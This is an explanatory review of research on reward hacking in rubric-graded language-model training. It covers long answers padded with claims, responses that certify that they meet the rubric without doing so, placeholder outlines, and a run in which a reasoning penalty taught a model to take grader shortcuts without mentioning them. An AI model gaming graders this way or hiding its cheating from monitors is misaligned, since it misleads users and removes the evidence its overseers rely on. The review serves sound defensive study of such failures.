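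Because the panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They showed the model the rubric, had it write responses, and calculated how likely the model would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

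That test also showed that little of the rubric score reflected ability. When the untrained model could see the criteria, the panel scored it 0.75 in medicine, about twice the highest score that the model trained with the weak judge reached without seeing them. The untrained model could already produce most of the required content and mainly didn't know what the criteria were.

### A stricter judge and a one-sided rubric

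Even with the strong judge, the model learned to write responses that scored higher on the rubric but were worse by other standards. The panel of three models compared the original and trained models' answers to 500 medical questions, once with the rubric and once without it. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't. Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of those (70 percent) the panel chose the trained model when it used the rubric and the original when it didn't.

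The judges who didn't have the rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

These judges had no rubric for the individual question, but their instructions told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters compared with 2,086. On the judges' scale, an answer with 10 claims and one error gets about 5 for factual correctness, while an answer with 30 claims and three errors gets about 3, although the error rate is the same. In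 a subset of 200 questions, answers that met more of the rubric's content requirements tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false barely changed. Training may therefore have made the answers longer without raising their error rate, though a patient who acts on one of the extra false claims could still be harmed.

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded what a response included. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature. Only 8.6 percent rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

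With these weights, the gain on presence criteria added about 13.4 points to the score out of 100, and the loss on absence criteria subtracted less than 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points and still come out 9 points ahead. A weighted average allows gains on some criteria to compensate for losses on others, and training produces this trade-off without anyone intending it. The result also fits Holmström and Milgrom's prediction that effort moves toward whatever the reward measures.

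The imbalance is hard to correct by adding penalties, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer should contain but not all the ways it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether more balanced rubrics would help. When the same trained model was tested on questions from HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5 percent of their weight on what an answer should leave out, its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The model was not trained on those rubrics, so the result doesn't show what training on them would have done.

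A stronger judge reduced the decline in the overall rating. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

### From graded answers to agents' reasoning

These rubrics grade finished answers to questions, not an agent's reasoning or actions, so their percentages don't transfer to reasoning scores. But reasoning rubrics probably also reward including things more than leaving things out. R-IDEA gives points for citing findings and listing alternative diagnoses, and the Formula 1 checklist gives points for completing steps. An agent trained on either could score higher by writing or doing more of the listed things, whether or not they helped.

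Written reasoning may be even less constrained in length than answers are, because users often don't read it. But many agent tasks have an outcome check, which can give developers the warning that Mahmoud and colleagues had to get from a panel. If the reasoning score rises during training while the success rate stalls, the agent may be learning to raise the judge's score without reasoning better, or it may be learning a skill that the tasks don't test. A developer would have to read some of the trajectories to find out.

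### Hiding part of the rubric at each step

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by randomly ignoring some of the criteria in each training step. They graded all responses to the same question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. A trick that satisfies only one criterion adds nothing to the score when that criterion is ignored.

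Suppose one response beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both responses lead by 2 points on average. But the variance of the lead is 4 for the first response and 1 for the second, so training rewards the advantage on a single criterion less consistently. Yang and colleagues offer this as an unproven intuition for why dropout might work.

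They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers on benchmarks outside the training data. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters). Overclaimed criteria are those that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

| Subject and share of criteria dropped | Highest score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Criteria overclaimed, steps 400–600 |
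|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine, about half | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science, none | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science, about half | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. Stopping early would have helped more. Without dropout, the science model peaked at 67.5 around step 200, which is 10 points above the average late in training with dropout, though the peak is slightly inflated because it is the best of 30 measurements. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't afford a stronger judge to determine when to stop. For smaller models, the benefit ranged from nothing to 5.3 points.

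Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

They also tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses to a question. It did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with an average late score of 27.0 in medicine compared with 28.2. The criteria that separate responses may be the ones the model is learning to exploit, so giving them more weight would speed up the exploitation. This effect is separate from whether weights change a benchmark's ranking, because a model in training can adapt to the weights.

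### Responses that certify themselves

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *OPD Before RL* that some trained models learned to get credit by declaring that their answers were good. They compared two ways to prepare a small model for training on rubric rewards. In both, a larger teacher model is given the rubric and the small model isn't. In the conventional method, the small model learns to imitate complete answers written by the teacher. In the alternative, called on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answer, and the teacher provides a probability for each possible next word at every point in that answer.

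One science task was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The conventionally prepared model wrote that its answer derived the result, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria, but the answer contained no derivation. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gave this answer a perfect score of 1.000. The model prepared by distillation supplied formulas and scored 0.648.

After 600 steps of rubric training, a keyword search found claims of this kind, or mentions of the rubric, in 75.2 percent of the conventionally prepared model's responses and 1.7 percent of the other model's. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with new instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each content criterion.

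| Preparation before rubric training | Flagged responses | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

The judge's new verdicts lowered the score from 0.830 to 0.422, and a separate check that removed credit for missing or empty quotations lowered it to 0.404. The judge could evidently recognize most of the empty claims once its instructions mentioned them. But these responses came from a model trained against the old instructions. A model trained against the new ones might learn to write passages that are easy to quote but still inadequate.

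The table also overstates how well distillation works in general. Regrading changed only the scores of flagged responses, so it could not detect tricks that the keywords missed. In a separate test on unseen science questions, GPT-4o-mini had to quote evidence for every response. Distillation still led, but by 0.735 to 0.682 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.829 to 0.815 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

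Under the conventional method, the small model may have copied the habit of claiming compliance from its teacher, which was instructed to maximize the rubric score. When the researchers removed that instruction in another run, the model gamed the rubric differently, by writing outlines that told the reader to "discuss" or "provide" the required content. It got full marks for an answer about computer storage that explained almost nothing. A rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6 percent of its responses late in training, and regrading lowered its average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

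Unearned claims also leave training with fewer useful comparisons. At step 600, all eight responses to a question received full marks in 41.2 percent of cases. Every response's score then equals the group average, so the rubric provides no signal favoring a real answer over an empty one. An agent could similarly claim to have verified a customer's identity or checked a total, so a judge should look for the tool call rather than rely on the agent's statement.

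### Attacking a rubric before training on it

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find a rubric's gaps before the trained model does. One language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer is Paris, so a response that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric until the response loses points. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

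The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Rubrics that a language model wrote in a single attempt picked the better response 70.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for the best competing method and 77.1 percent for the repaired rubrics. Accuracy dropped to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing actual bad responses.

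Three small models trained on the repaired rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. In the other two, a competing method led only before the evaluation adjusted for length or style. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking because they didn't track how much false credit the models earned during training. The repairs cover only flaws that the attacker can find and the quality judge can recognize.

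### A penalty that taught silence

Rewards that depend on written reasoning can also change what a model reveals about its actions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to pass the grader's checks without properly solving the task) also affected the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty reached the reasoning by accident.

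Over the run, the model openly discussed shortcuts in its reasoning 61 percent less, measured by how often it used related terms. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 80 of them, down from 89, and left 46 unmentioned, up from about 11. The 61 percent drop therefore greatly overstates the fall in how many shortcuts a reader could have found from the reasoning. The model may have discussed each one more briefly.

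In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests the penalty on the text caused the decline in the other run, although two runs can differ for other reasons. A judge of reasoning quality that deducts points for a stated plan to cheat would create the same incentive. An agent could raise its reasoning score by leaving the plan out, and its monitors would lose that evidence.

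### Rewards that depend only on the answer

Developers can avoid rewarding fluent explanations by rewarding only correct answers, but then a lucky guess earns as much as a sound solution. For *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Human raters judged whether the steps were valid, using arithmetic checkers and running the code. The researchers then sorted the solutions by whether the reasoning was valid and whether the answer was correct.

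A reward that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise depends only on the answer, by definition. The researchers also tested two models trained specifically to score reasoning steps. These models' scores also tracked the correctness of the answer much more closely than the validity of the steps. The models scored lucky guesses about as high as sound solutions, and sound reasoning that ended in a wrong answer about as low as thoroughly bad work. The researchers attribute this to how such models are trained, typically on solutions selected for their correct final answers.

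Pure luck is a smaller problem for training than for judging a single run. If a guess succeeds 25 percent of the time and a sound method 90 percent, then over many attempts an outcome reward will favor the sound method. The greater danger is a shortcut that works reliably on the training problems and fails elsewhere, such as applying a fixed formula whenever a question contains the word "average". More attempts at the same kind of problem won't expose it. To discourage such shortcuts, Wang and colleagues add a reward for steps whose implied answer stays stable when small changes are made to the model's internal state.

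A reasoning score could also correct the outcome reward. Xie and colleagues try to do this in mathematics with step-by-step rubrics. For example, one could score four responses to the same question, giving equal weight to the answer and the reasoning.

| Response | Advantage, answer only | Advantage, accurate reasoning score added | Advantage, every response gets full marks for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
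| Sound reasoning, right answer | +1 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Unsound reasoning, right answer | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Sound reasoning, wrong answer | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unsound reasoning, wrong answer | −1 | −1.41 | −1 |

With an accurate judge, training no longer reinforces lucky answers or discourages sound attempts that failed. If the model learns to get full marks for reasoning every time, the advantages become the same as they would be without a reasoning score.
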